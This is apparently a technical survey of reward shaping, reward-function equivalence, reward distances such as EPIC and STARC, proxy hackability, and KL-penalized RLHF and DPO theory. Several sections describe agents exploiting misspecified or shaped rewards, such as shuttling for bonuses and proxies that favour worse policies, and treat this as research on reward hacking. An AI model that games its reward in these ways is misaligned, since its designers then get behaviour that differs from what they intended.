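A designer may want to improve the potential during training. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to this case in 2012, with the bonus γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s). The sum telescopes as before, provided that the bonus uses the same potential for a state when the agent leaves it as when the agent arrived. Suppose the agent arrives at W when its potential is 5, and an update lowers it to 3 before the agent leaves. If the new value is subtracted on leaving, a trip from S to W and back earns a net bonus of 4.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.8.

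Other parts of a training system can also break the cancellation. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when the guarantees still hold with common components such as replay buffers and reward normalization. One component that can break the cancellation is clipping, which many systems use to stabilize training by limiting each reward to between −1 and 1. In the waypoint example, clipping turns the 4.5 for entering W into 1, and both the −5 for going back and the −4 for entering the goal (a reward of 1 minus a charge of 5) into −1. Finishing is then worth 0.1 and shuttling about 0.53, so shuttling becomes the better policy.

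Potentials can also depend on actions, which lets a designer recommend what to do as well as where to be. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed this in 2003, with the bonus γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. But the amount left after telescoping is now −Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state. At W, the true values of finishing and going back to S are 1 and 0.81, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. If the designer recommends finishing by giving it a potential of 0.5 and gives going back a potential of 0, the shaped values are 0.5 and 0.81, so an agent that picks the larger value goes back. To correct for this, the agent adds the potential back and chooses the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a), where Q′ is the shaped value.

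### Converting arbitrary advice

People often find it easier to give advice such as "reward moves to the right" than to write down a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such advice into a potential. While the agent learns the task, a second learner estimates a potential Φ(s, a), using the negative of the advice as its reward. The agent receives the change in this potential as a bonus. They argued that only the potential's initial value would bias the agent's choices, so starting it at zero would remove the need to correct for this bias.

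*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan coauthored, identified the mistake. The term left over at time t is the current potential Φₜ(s, a), not the initial one, and by then it may be far from zero. Once the second learner has converged, the bonus equals the advice on average, so the agent is back to training on a plain bonus, with all its risks. The original experiments did not reveal the problem because they used only good advice, such as rewarding moves right and down in a grid with the goal at the bottom right.

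Adding Φₜ(s, a) back when choosing actions restores the guarantee, but in Behboudian and colleagues' experiments the corrected method no longer sped up learning. This is unsurprising, because the correction removes the advice from the comparison between actions that it was meant to influence. Their alternative keeps the advice separate from the agent's values, lets it bias the choice of actions early on, and gradually reduces its weight to zero, so misleading advice cannot change the final optimum.

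Forbes and colleagues describe another approach for episodic tasks. It adds arbitrary bonuses to the reward during an episode and subtracts them all at the last step, scaled up to offset discounting. It works only if no bonus depends on the agent's later actions.

### Claims about language-model rewards

When a language model writes a response, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action is a token, and the episode ends when the response does. The condition at the end of an episode therefore applies to every response.

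*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, then adds a score q, between 0 and 1, for the quality of the reasoning. Correct answers now earn 0.8 + 0.2q, and wrong ones still earn 0. This changes the set of optimal policies, although the paper presents a theorem that it doesn't. Under the original reward, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal. Under the new one, a policy that always answers correctly with q = 0.5 is no longer optimal, because it earns 0.9 and one with q = 0.9 earns 0.98.

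The proof mishandles the end of the response. It uses the quality score as the potential, so the bonuses over a whole response add up to the discounted score of the finished text. Grześ's condition sets this leftover term to zero. Under that condition, and with a potential of zero for the bare prompt, the total bonus would be zero for every response, so it could not favour better-reasoned correct answers over others, which was the purpose of the score.

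A weaker claim is true if a policy can put all its probability on the best response to each prompt. Any policy that is optimal under the new reward then answers correctly whenever a correct answer is possible. A more limited model may have to trade accuracy for style. For example, a policy that is right 90% of the time with q = 0.1 earns 0.74, while one that is right 80% of the time with q = 0.9 earns 0.78.

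The small weight on q does not always limit its influence. The training algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. When all the responses are correct, the factor of 0.2 cancels out, and the quality score affects the update as much as it would with a weight of 1. Still, one model with 7 billion parameters averaged 46.0% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks with the score and 44.0% without it. That result is specific to this score, and another score with the same formula could lower accuracy.

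In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model to divide a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress towards the current one. They use the score as a potential and argue that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the optimal policies. Their proof assumes a task that never ends, but their episodes do end.

The paper's numerical check shows the effect in a task with three states, where the best policy is worth 0.9. By the proof, the shaped value with a potential of 1 everywhere should be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The paper reports 0.71, and the difference of 0.81 is the discounted potential of the final state. All four potentials tested left the best policy unchanged, but others would change it. With a potential of −2 at the final state and zero elsewhere, finishing is worth −0.72, which is less than the −0.47 for going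 back and forth between the other two states. The paper's system never produces negative scores, so this exact case can't arise there. But in a task with two endings, a positive score can also reverse which policy is best, as in the example of 0.8 against 1.

A second gap appears when the subgoal changes. The bonus for each step uses the same subgoal for both potentials. When an agent completes a subgoal, the bonus adds its high score on that subgoal, but the next step subtracts its score on the new subgoal, which may be close to zero. The agent keeps the difference, so completing a subgoal earns something close to a plain bonus. Their system also replans at regular intervals. If a new plan repeats a subgoal that the agent can undo and redo, the agent could collect the bonus again, much like the cyclist. Using the next subgoal in the added term, together with a zero potential at the end,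 would restore the cancellation.

Other recent proposals do meet the terminal condition. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how much of a response remains, on a scale from −1 (a lot) to 0 (none). They suggest using its prediction as a potential, set to zero at the token that ends the response, with the same discount as the task and the predictor frozen while the policy trains. The potential would also need to be zero wherever a length limit cuts a response off. Under these conditions the bonus cannot make the optimal responses shorter, so a developer who wants brevity for its own sake has to include it in the target objective. They did not test the proposal by training a policy with it.

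Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, apply potential-based shaping to simulated robots. They use a small vision-language model to label which of two images is closer to the goal, then train a second model on these labels to produce the potential. They set the potential to zero at terminal states and keep it below 0.9 elsewhere. The theorem holds for any bounded potential, so they can use a small model despite its labelling errors, which may slow learning but do not change which policy is best.

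### Why the same optimum may be harder to learn

The theorem holds for any potential, but the choice of potential strongly affects how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates come from the potential. Shaping therefore amounts to giving the agent a first guess at how good each state is, which speeds up learning if the guess is good and slows it if the agent has to unlearn a bad one.

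The ideal potential is the true optimal value of each state. In the waypoint task these values are 0.9 for S and 1 for W. With them as potentials, both steps on the way to the goal have a shaped reward of exactly 0, while turning back from W gives −0.19, so the agent can find the best action by looking only one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would not need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate. For a grid where moves succeed about 80% of the time, Ng, Harada and Russell used the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

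A badly chosen potential can mislead an agent even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose the waypoint task also has a dead end one step from S, where the agent can stay but earns no task reward, and we mistakenly give it a potential of 5. The agent gets a shaping reward of 4.5 for entering and −0.5 for each step it stays. Its discounted total approaches zero in the long run, as the theorem requires, but stays above 0.9, the value of finishing the task, for the first 16 steps. An agent that does not look far enough ahead will keep going there.

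Changing a bonus so that it preserves the best policy can also remove the incentive that made the bonus useful. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are extremely rare, Forbes and colleagues found that none of the earlier policy-preserving methods they tested did better than an ordinary exploration bonus without that guarantee.

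## Proofs about when two reward functions are equivalent or close

Potential-based shaping preserves the ordering of all policies, and so does doubling every reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the complete list of changes that do. They assume a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent can reach every state. Two reward functions then order all policies the same way if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

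- *Potential-based shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case, as long as the agent keeps receiving it after the task is finished.
- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Next-state redistribution* changes how much an action pays in each possible next state but keeps the action's average reward the same.

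As an example of redistribution, suppose a robot that steps onto ice gets across 80% of the time and falls 20% of the time. If the reward is 10 for crossing and 0 for falling, the average is 8. A reward of 5 for crossing and 20 for falling also averages 8, so every policy keeps its value, even though falling is now rewarded more than crossing. Redistribution also lets us assign any reward to moves that can never happen. But redistribution is safe only under the given odds. If the robot fell half the time, the first reward would average 5 and the second 12.5.

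### Why no other change works

The proof describes each policy by its *visit counts*. For each state and action, these add up the probability that the agent takes that action in that state at each step, with later steps discounted. A policy's value is then a weighted sum of expected rewards:

J(π) = Σ (visit count of s, a) × (expected reward of a in s)

In the one-step problem with outcomes A, B and C, the visit counts are the probabilities of the three outcomes, so the policies form a triangle with "always A", "always B" and "always C" at its corners. Policies of equal value lie on parallel straight lines across the triangle. With the true rewards of 3, 2 and 0, the line through "always B" meets the opposite edge at the policy that chooses A with probability 2/3 and C otherwise. With the cubed rewards of 27, 8 and 0, it meets that edge where the probability of A is 8/27. The lines therefore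 have a different slope, and the cubed rewards rank some pairs of policies in the opposite order.

Two rewards rank all policies the same way only if their lines coincide and their values increase in the same direction. One value function must then equal a times the other plus b, where a > 0. Scaling the reward can produce any such a, and shaping it can produce any b. The remaining step is to find the reward changes that leave every policy's value unchanged.

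Redistribution doesn't affect any policy's value, because it doesn't alter expected rewards. To find the other changes that preserve every policy's value, Skalse and Abate count dimensions. With three states and two actions, there are six expected rewards. There are also six visit counts, but they span only four dimensions, because an agent can act in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. So there are two independent ways to change the expected rewards without affecting any policy's value. Shaping accounts for all of these changes, because it also has two degrees of freedom: three potentials, less one for the requirement that the average potential over the starting states is zero.

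### Returns, policies and human choices

A designer may care about something other than the ordering of policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward preserve other quantities in a fixed environment. The table combines their results with the equivalence theorem and leaves out rewards for moves that never occur.

| Quantity | Shaping | Redistribution | Positive scaling |
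|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each action in each state | no | yes | no |
| Return of each complete run | only with zero potential at the start | no | no |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | only with equal potentials at all starting states | no | no |
| Policies that choose better actions more often | yes | yes | no |
| Ordering of all policies | yes | yes | yes |
| Set of optimal policies | yes | yes | yes, and many other changes |

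Redistribution changes returns because a return depends on what happened in a particular run. A run in which the robot crosses the ice has a return of 10 under one reward and 5 under the other. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that shaping and positive scaling together correspond exactly to multiplying every return by a positive number and adding a constant.

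Far more changes preserve the optimal policies. We can assign any value to each state, set the reward of each optimal action so that it achieves exactly that value, and give every other action any reward too low to achieve it. In the one-step problem, rewards of 3, −50 and 1 give the same best policy as the original ones.

The noisy comparisons in the table follow the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the log-odds of preferring one run to another equal the difference between their returns. People would then choose an outcome worth 3 over one worth 2 about 73% of the time, but they would choose one worth 27 over one worth 8 almost every time. The frequency of mistakes therefore reveals the size of the gap, which error-free comparisons do not. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on people making mistakes in exactly this pattern, and on having enough data to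 measure the frequencies. Error-free choices between gambles would also reveal information about the gaps. For example, someone who prefers B to a coin flip between A and C cannot be following the cubed rewards.

### Proxies that can never mislead

A proxy might be safe even if it treats some policies as equally good when the target does not, as long as it never prefers the worse of two policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call such a pair of rewards *unhackable*. A reward that gives every policy the same value meets this condition with any target, but it is useless for training.

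They proved that if a pair of rewards is unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies, and neither reward is constant across policies, then the two rewards order all policies identically. By the equivalence theorem, the proxy in such a pair must equal the target up to shaping, scaling and redistribution.

The triangle shows why. Each reward has a direction in which its value rises fastest. If those directions differ, we can move from any policy inside the triangle in a direction that raises one value and lowers the other. The same argument works in longer tasks, with visit counts in place of probabilities.

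Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B or C. It never reverses the true ranking of the three sure choices, because it ranks A first and B and C equally. But it gives a higher expected reward to a policy that picks A 10% of the time and C otherwise than to always choosing B, and switching from B to that policy lowers the expected true reward from 2 to 0.3.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that the same result holds even if we consider only policies within any fixed margin of the proxy's optimum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. With the proxy above, moving from 95% A and 5% B to 96% A and 4% C raises the proxy score from 0.95 to 0.96 but lowers the true reward from 2.95 to 2.88.

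A finite set of policies has gaps between its members, so a proxy can tie two of them without reversing the target's order on any pair. If we gradually lower B's reward from 2, B stays ahead of C until its reward reaches 0, where they tie. Lowering it further reverses their order. Stopping at the tie gives a proxy that is not equivalent to the target but never contradicts it on the sure choices. Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that such proxies exist for finite sets of policies, including the deterministic policies of any finite environment. They state the theorem for sets with at least two distinguishable policies, but two are not enough, because a proxy that ties them is constant and one that separates them either matches the target's ordering or reverses it.

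Small changes can make an unhackable proxy hackable, as their example of a cleaning robot shows. The robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable over the possible sets of rooms. If the proxy omits the bedroom too, it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, leaving things out is safe if their total value is no greater than the value of any single thing that remains. Even the first proxy fails once the robot can act at random, because it gives a higher reward for a 50% chance of cleaning the attic than for certainly cleaning the kitchen.

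Skalse, Howe and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and they recommend checking the resulting policies before deployment. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a loss of 0.07 in true reward as hacking, the same as a disastrous loss, and it includes policy changes that training would be very unlikely to make.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

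To separate small mismatches from serious ones, we need a measure of how far apart two rewards are. Subtracting one from the other does not work. Multiplying a reward by a thousand gives an equivalent reward with very different values, and negating a tiny reward reverses how it orders policies while barely changing its values.

Three published distances avoid this problem in the same way. They replace each reward function with a standard representative of the reward functions equivalent to it, divide that representative by its size, and measure the distance between the results. In the one-step problem, we can get the representative by subtracting the average of the three rewards from each reward, and its size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares.

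| Step | True reward | Cubed | Doubled, plus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for A, B, C | 3, 2, 0 | 27, 8, 0 | 11, 9, 5 |
| Subtract the average | 1.33, 0.33, −1.67 | 15.33, −3.67, −11.67 | 2.67, 0.67, −3.33 |
| Divide by the length | 0.62, 0.15, −0.77 | 0.78, −0.19, −0.59 | 0.62, 0.15, −0.77 |
| Distance from true reward | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |

The largest possible distance is 2, for rewards that order all policies in opposite ways. The earlier proxy, with rewards of 3, 2 and 2.999, is at a distance of 1.54, although it has the right optimum.

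The methods differ mainly in how they choose the representative. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first of them, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It replaces R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn independently from fixed distributions. If shaping raises the potential of s′ by 1, the first term rises by γ and the second falls by γ. The potential of s cancels in the same way between the first and third terms, and the last term removes constants. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a chosen distribution of moves and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). This combines the last two steps of the recipe and gives half the Euclidean distance, or 0.21 for the true and cubed rewards in the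 table.

EPIC's random next states may include some that the agent could never reach from s. Wulfe and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which draws next states from the environment's real transition probabilities. However, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues showed that impossible transitions can still affect DARD. In their counterexample, the agent cycles through three states in a fixed order whatever it does, and two rewards differ only on transitions that never occur. Every policy has the same value under both rewards, but the DARD distance between the rewards is positive.

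Their own family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), requires a representative that removes redistribution as well as shaping. One choice starts from the value V of each state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random, and replaces each reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where the average is now over the real next states. This is how much better action a is than the fixed policy's usual behaviour in state s. In the one-step problem, V is the average of the three rewards, which is why the table subtracts it.

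### Bounds on the worst loss

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the loss in true reward. For any two reward functions, some policy change that does not lower the proxy score reduces the true reward by at least a constant times the STARC distance between the two functions times the range of achievable true rewards. Together with their upper bound, this makes a small distance both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance that gives both bounds must be within constant factors of STARC.

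In the one-step problem, the two constants are 0.5 and about 1.15. The worst loss, as a share of the range, is always between these two multiples of the Euclidean distance. For cubing, the limits are 0.21 and 0.48, and the actual worst loss, the earlier drop from 2 to about 0.89, is 0.37 of the range.

EPIC has an upper bound too. Gleave and colleagues proved that using the proxy's optimal policy instead of the target's costs at most

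16 · K · (size of the true reward) · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

where K reflects how well the chosen distribution of moves covers the moves that the two optimal policies make. But Skalse, Motwani and colleagues proved that no bound of the STARC kind, relative to the range of achievable rewards, holds for EPIC in any environment.

The reason is that EPIC does not account for redistribution. Suppose two buttons each lead to state H or state T with equal probability. The first button gives 1 more reward than the second under the target and 1 less under the proxy. Suppose we also add 1,000 to both rewards for reaching H and subtract 1,000 for reaching T. These amounts average to zero, so the target and the proxy still rank the buttons in opposite orders. But the two rewards are now almost perfectly correlated, and their EPIC distance is close to zero. EPIC's own bound still holds because it compares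 the loss with the size of the reward, which is now huge. The range is a better scale for judging the agent's behaviour, since the agent can't influence whether it gains or loses the 1,000, and a loss of 1 is the most its choice can cause.

EPIC also lacks a lower bound. Suppose that pressing a button in one state randomly either leaves the agent there or moves it to a second state, and nothing else is rewarded. One reward function gives 1 for staying and 0.1 for moving, and the other swaps these amounts. Whatever the probabilities of staying and moving, both functions rank policies by how often they press the button, with earlier presses counting more. But the EPIC distance between the two functions is positive.

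### The case for ignoring the dynamics

Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. For example, even a terrible proxy causes no regret in an environment where actions have no effect. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the environment in advance.

EPIC needs only the states, the actions and the discount factor. This helps a designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities or plans to use the same reward in several environments. EPIC's bound applies to all of them if the chosen distribution covers the relevant moves. A STARC distance of zero in one environment doesn't guarantee that two rewards are equivalent in another. For example, the two rewards in the ice example have a STARC distance of zero but stop being equivalent when the ice gets more slippery.

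Gleave and colleagues give a similar example on a small grid. Two rewards have the same optimal route when every move succeeds, but one penalises falling off a cliff beside that route. If the agent sometimes slips, the best route under that reward moves away from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, but watching agents trained where every move succeeds would reveal no difference.

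Skalse, Motwani and colleagues reply that STARC can be computed from sampled moves, without a formula for the dynamics, and that for a new environment we can sample from that one instead. This is a good answer when the new environment is available for testing, but a designer often has to judge a reward before it is available.

### How well the distances predict regret

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained reward models on synthetic data generated from the true reward, then trained agents on each model. They computed the distances below using moves from an agent acting at random. Returns closer to zero are better.

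| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from true reward | True return in the original maze | True return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations (state only) | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations (state and action) | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
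| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC distance separated the good reward models from the bad ones even in the altered maze, except for Mirage, which the researchers designed to defeat the method. Mirage matches the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, so the distance was tiny. When the researchers added moves from an expert that often got around the wall, the distance rose to 0.40. EPIC can therefore miss an error in a place that the test moves seldom visit, even if a trained agent would go directly there.

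Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared 223 ways of measuring distance, including EPIC, DARD and many STARC variants, on small random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. In each environment they generated pairs of random rewards and blended one into the other in 16 steps, to get both close and distant pairs. For each of the resulting 49,152 comparisons, they computed how much an agent would lose by following the optimal policy for the wrong reward, as a share of the achievable range.

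The correlation with this loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC, all computed with Euclidean lengths. Replacing the Euclidean lengths with sums of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. Skipping the division by size reduced the correlation to about 0.15.

Part of STARC's lead seems to come from how the methods treat unlikely moves. Weighting each move by its probability raised EPIC to 0.823 and DARD to 0.831. The best of the 223 measures, at 0.876, used such weights and did not fully remove redistribution. The experiment's design probably also favoured STARC, because the researchers drew a separate random reward for every possible next state, and this creates a lot of the variation that only STARC removes. The experiment also measured regret between optimal policies, while STARC's theorems concern the worst pair of policies.

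### What limits the bounds

The theorems guarantee that the constants exist, but not that they are small. A loss cannot exceed the whole range, so an upper bound is informative only when the constant times the distance is below 1. STARC's constants depend on the environment and on the choices made at each step of the recipe. They were close together in the one-step problem, but are not guaranteed to be in larger ones. For EPIC, K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states when the chosen distribution is uniform. In an environment with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, K could reach 4,096, and the full multiplier would be about 1.3 million. The bound would still guarantee that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it would give almost no information at a distance of 0.05.

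STARC's proofs also require finitely many states and actions, whereas Gleave and colleagues extend EPIC's bound to continuous spaces under an added smoothness assumption. STARC distances can still be estimated in continuous environments by sampling, and Skalse, Motwani and colleagues tried this with a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the actual distance is 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The estimates are in the expected order but too inaccurate to use in a regret bound. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues attribute the error to sampling noise, which adds up because the calculation sums absolute values.

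## Proofs about reward optimization with a KL penalty

The regret bounds for reward distances can contain constants above a million. With a KL penalty, the optimum has an explicit formula, and a much simpler bound follows from it. For a single prompt x, the RLHF objective is

J_β(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E averages over the responses y that the policy π produces, r is the learned reward, π₀ is the reference policy and β is the weight of the penalty. Training maximizes the average of this quantity over prompts. If a policy can set its response probabilities for each prompt without affecting the others, we can study one prompt at a time, as we did one input at a time for calibrated losses.

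### The penalized optimum

As in the toy problem, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/β):

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why no policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

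J_β(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy affects only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. So π* is the only optimum, and every other policy has a penalized regret of exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*). *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) includes this identity. In the toy problem with rewards of 3, 2 and 0 and β = 1, training on doubled rewards gave a policy whose penalized value was about 0.09 below the maximum. The KL divergence from that policy to the optimum is also about 0.09.

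Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the penalized optimum, even if the constant differs between prompts, such as 10 for coding questions and 0 for medical ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Conversely, if two rewards have the same optimum at the same β, the formula gives them the same log-ratio, so they can differ only by a constant for each prompt on the responses that the reference policy can produce. Far fewer changes to the reward are harmless than without a penalty, because the penalized optimum fixes the probability of every response, not just which one is best.

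Scaling the rewards acts like changing β, so a scaling factor that differs between prompts gives each prompt its own effective β. Some algorithms divide each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation but don't rescale the penalty, which in effect weakens the penalty on prompts where the rewards vary little.

### What the penalty gives up

The toy problem also showed that the penalized optimum earns less than the highest possible reward even when the reward model is perfect. To bound the shortfall, suppose the best response has reward r_max and the reference policy produces it with probability p. Then Z(x) is at least p·exp(r_max/β), so the best penalized value, β log Z(x), is at least r_max − β log(1/p). Since the penalty only subtracts from the reward, the optimum's average reward is at least as high as its penalized value, and the shortfall is at most β log(1/p). In the toy problem this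 bound is log 3, or about 1.10, and the actual shortfall is 0.36. For a language model, p can be tiny. With β = 0.05 and a best response that the reference policy produces once in a million attempts, the bound is 0.69, which is large if rewards range from 0 to 1.

A weaker penalty reduces this shortfall. In simulations with β at 1/2, 1/10 and 1/50, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* shows the learned policy moving from the reference policy towards the reward-maximizing one as β falls.

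Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for accepting the compromise. The penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the answers. A designer who accepts these reasons might treat the penalized true reward as the target, but the theorem does not determine how large β should be.

### What an error in the reward costs

Let r now be the true reward, r̂ the learned one, and d = r − r̂ the error for each response. Training on r̂ gives a policy π̂. By the closed form, the true optimum π* is π̂ reweighted by exp(d/β), so the regret identity becomes

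J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) = β log E[exp(d/β)] − E[d]

with both averages taken over responses from π̂. Suppose the learned reward is off by at most ε for every response, so that d always lies between −ε and ε. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, then gives

penalized regret ≤ ε² / (2β)

Without a penalty, the corresponding limit is 2ε, because the reward model may score the best response ε too low and another response ε too high. With the penalty, the limit depends on the square of the error, because the penalized objective is flat at its maximum and moving the policy slightly away from that point lowers the objective very little.

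For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the bound is 0.1 with the penalty and 0.2 without it, but the first limits the loss in the penalized objective (true reward minus the penalty) and the second limits the loss in true reward alone. In true reward alone, the penalized policy's shortfall can be as large as 0.1 plus the earlier β log(1/p) term. Lowering β shrinks the log term but enlarges the other. The 2ε bound also holds for the penalized objective, so the squared bound improves on it only when ε is less than 4β.

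The trained policy can behave very differently from the correct optimum even when its penalized regret is small. Suppose the reference policy picks A or B with equal probability, A's true reward is 0.14 higher than B's, and the reward model underrates A by 0.1 and overrates B by 0.1. With β = 0.05, the correct optimum chooses A 94% of the time and the trained policy chooses it 23% of the time. The penalized regret is only 0.083, the largest possible for this ε and β.

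The bound assumes that the error is small for *every* response, which is hard to satisfy. Learned reward models are accurate on average at best, and a few responses with very large errors can make the bound useless. This is one motivation for replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared one, as *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) does.

Some bounds depend only on average error. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* proves that if the learned reward never underrates a response, the penalized regret is at most the average of d²/β over the trained policy's own responses, where d is the learned reward's error on a response and β is the weight of the KL penalty. A short calculation improves this to d²/(2β). The condition on underrating matters because the policy rarely produces responses that the reward model underrates, so its own samples would not reveal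 those errors.

The square also affects how much data training needs. Errors in an estimated reward typically shrink as 1/√N for N samples, so their squares shrink as 1/N. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to tasks with many steps. The number of samples needed to reach a penalized regret of δ grows as 1/(βδ) when β is larger than δ, and as the usual 1/δ² when β is smaller. For β = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the first rate gives one fifth as many samples as the second.

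### From comparisons to a policy

Rafailov and colleagues showed how to combine the two steps of RLHF, fitting the reward model and training the policy, in a method they called direct preference optimization (DPO). Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u). Substituting the formula for the reward in terms of its optimal policy gives

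σ( β log(π*(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)) − β log(π*(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)) )

The term β log Z(x), which takes too much computation to evaluate, is the same for both responses and cancels. DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained, takes y₁ to be the response that people chose, and minimizes the logistic loss log(1 + e^−u), where u is the expression inside the outer brackets. This turns the whole procedure into a classification problem on pairs of responses, with no separate reward model.

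Every policy π that gives positive probability to the same responses as π₀ is the penalized optimum for the reward β log(π/π₀). So choosing a policy amounts to choosing a reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt and affects neither comparisons nor the optimum. Minimizing the loss over policies is therefore equivalent to minimizing it over rewards and then solving the penalized problem exactly.

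In the toy problem, where people prefer A to B about 73% of the time, DPO multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. The trained policy can therefore be far more one-sided than the people whose comparisons it learned from.

DPO finds the penalized optimum for people's true rewards if three conditions hold:

- *The policy class is unrestricted*, or at least contains the closed-form optimum. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, note that even the derivation of the loss needs this. Real language models have far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses, and Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can then reverse people's preferences.
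- *The reference policy and the data have full support.* The penalty is infinite for any response that the reference policy never produces, so its log-ratio is undefined. The comparisons must also link all the responses, because the loss contains no information about a response that nobody compared with anything.
- *People's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.* If they don't, DPO and exact two-step RLHF still agree with each other, since they minimize the same loss, but there is no true reward in the model's sense for either of them to recover.

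With finite data, full support is not enough. Viano and colleagues quote a bound on DPO's penalized regret that worsens when the data seldom include responses that candidate policies favour. For rewards between 0 and R, the bound also grows in proportion to R·e^(2R), so raising R from 1 to 5 makes it about 15,000 times larger. The exponential factor arises because nearly unanimous comparisons give little information about the size of a reward gap. A gap of 5 produces 99.3% agreement and a gap of 6 produces 99.8%, and distinguishing the two takes many comparisons. Viano and colleagues prove that adding ratings of how much better one response is than the other removes this factor.

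### Testing the Bradley–Terry assumption

The Bradley–Terry model requires more than a consistent ranking. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. The log-odds of each preference are log 9, or about 2.2. Under the model, log-odds equal differences in score, so the log-odds of A over C must be twice that, about 4.4, which means people must prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. If they do so only 90% of the time, no set of scores fits, even though the preferences consistently rank A above B and B above C.

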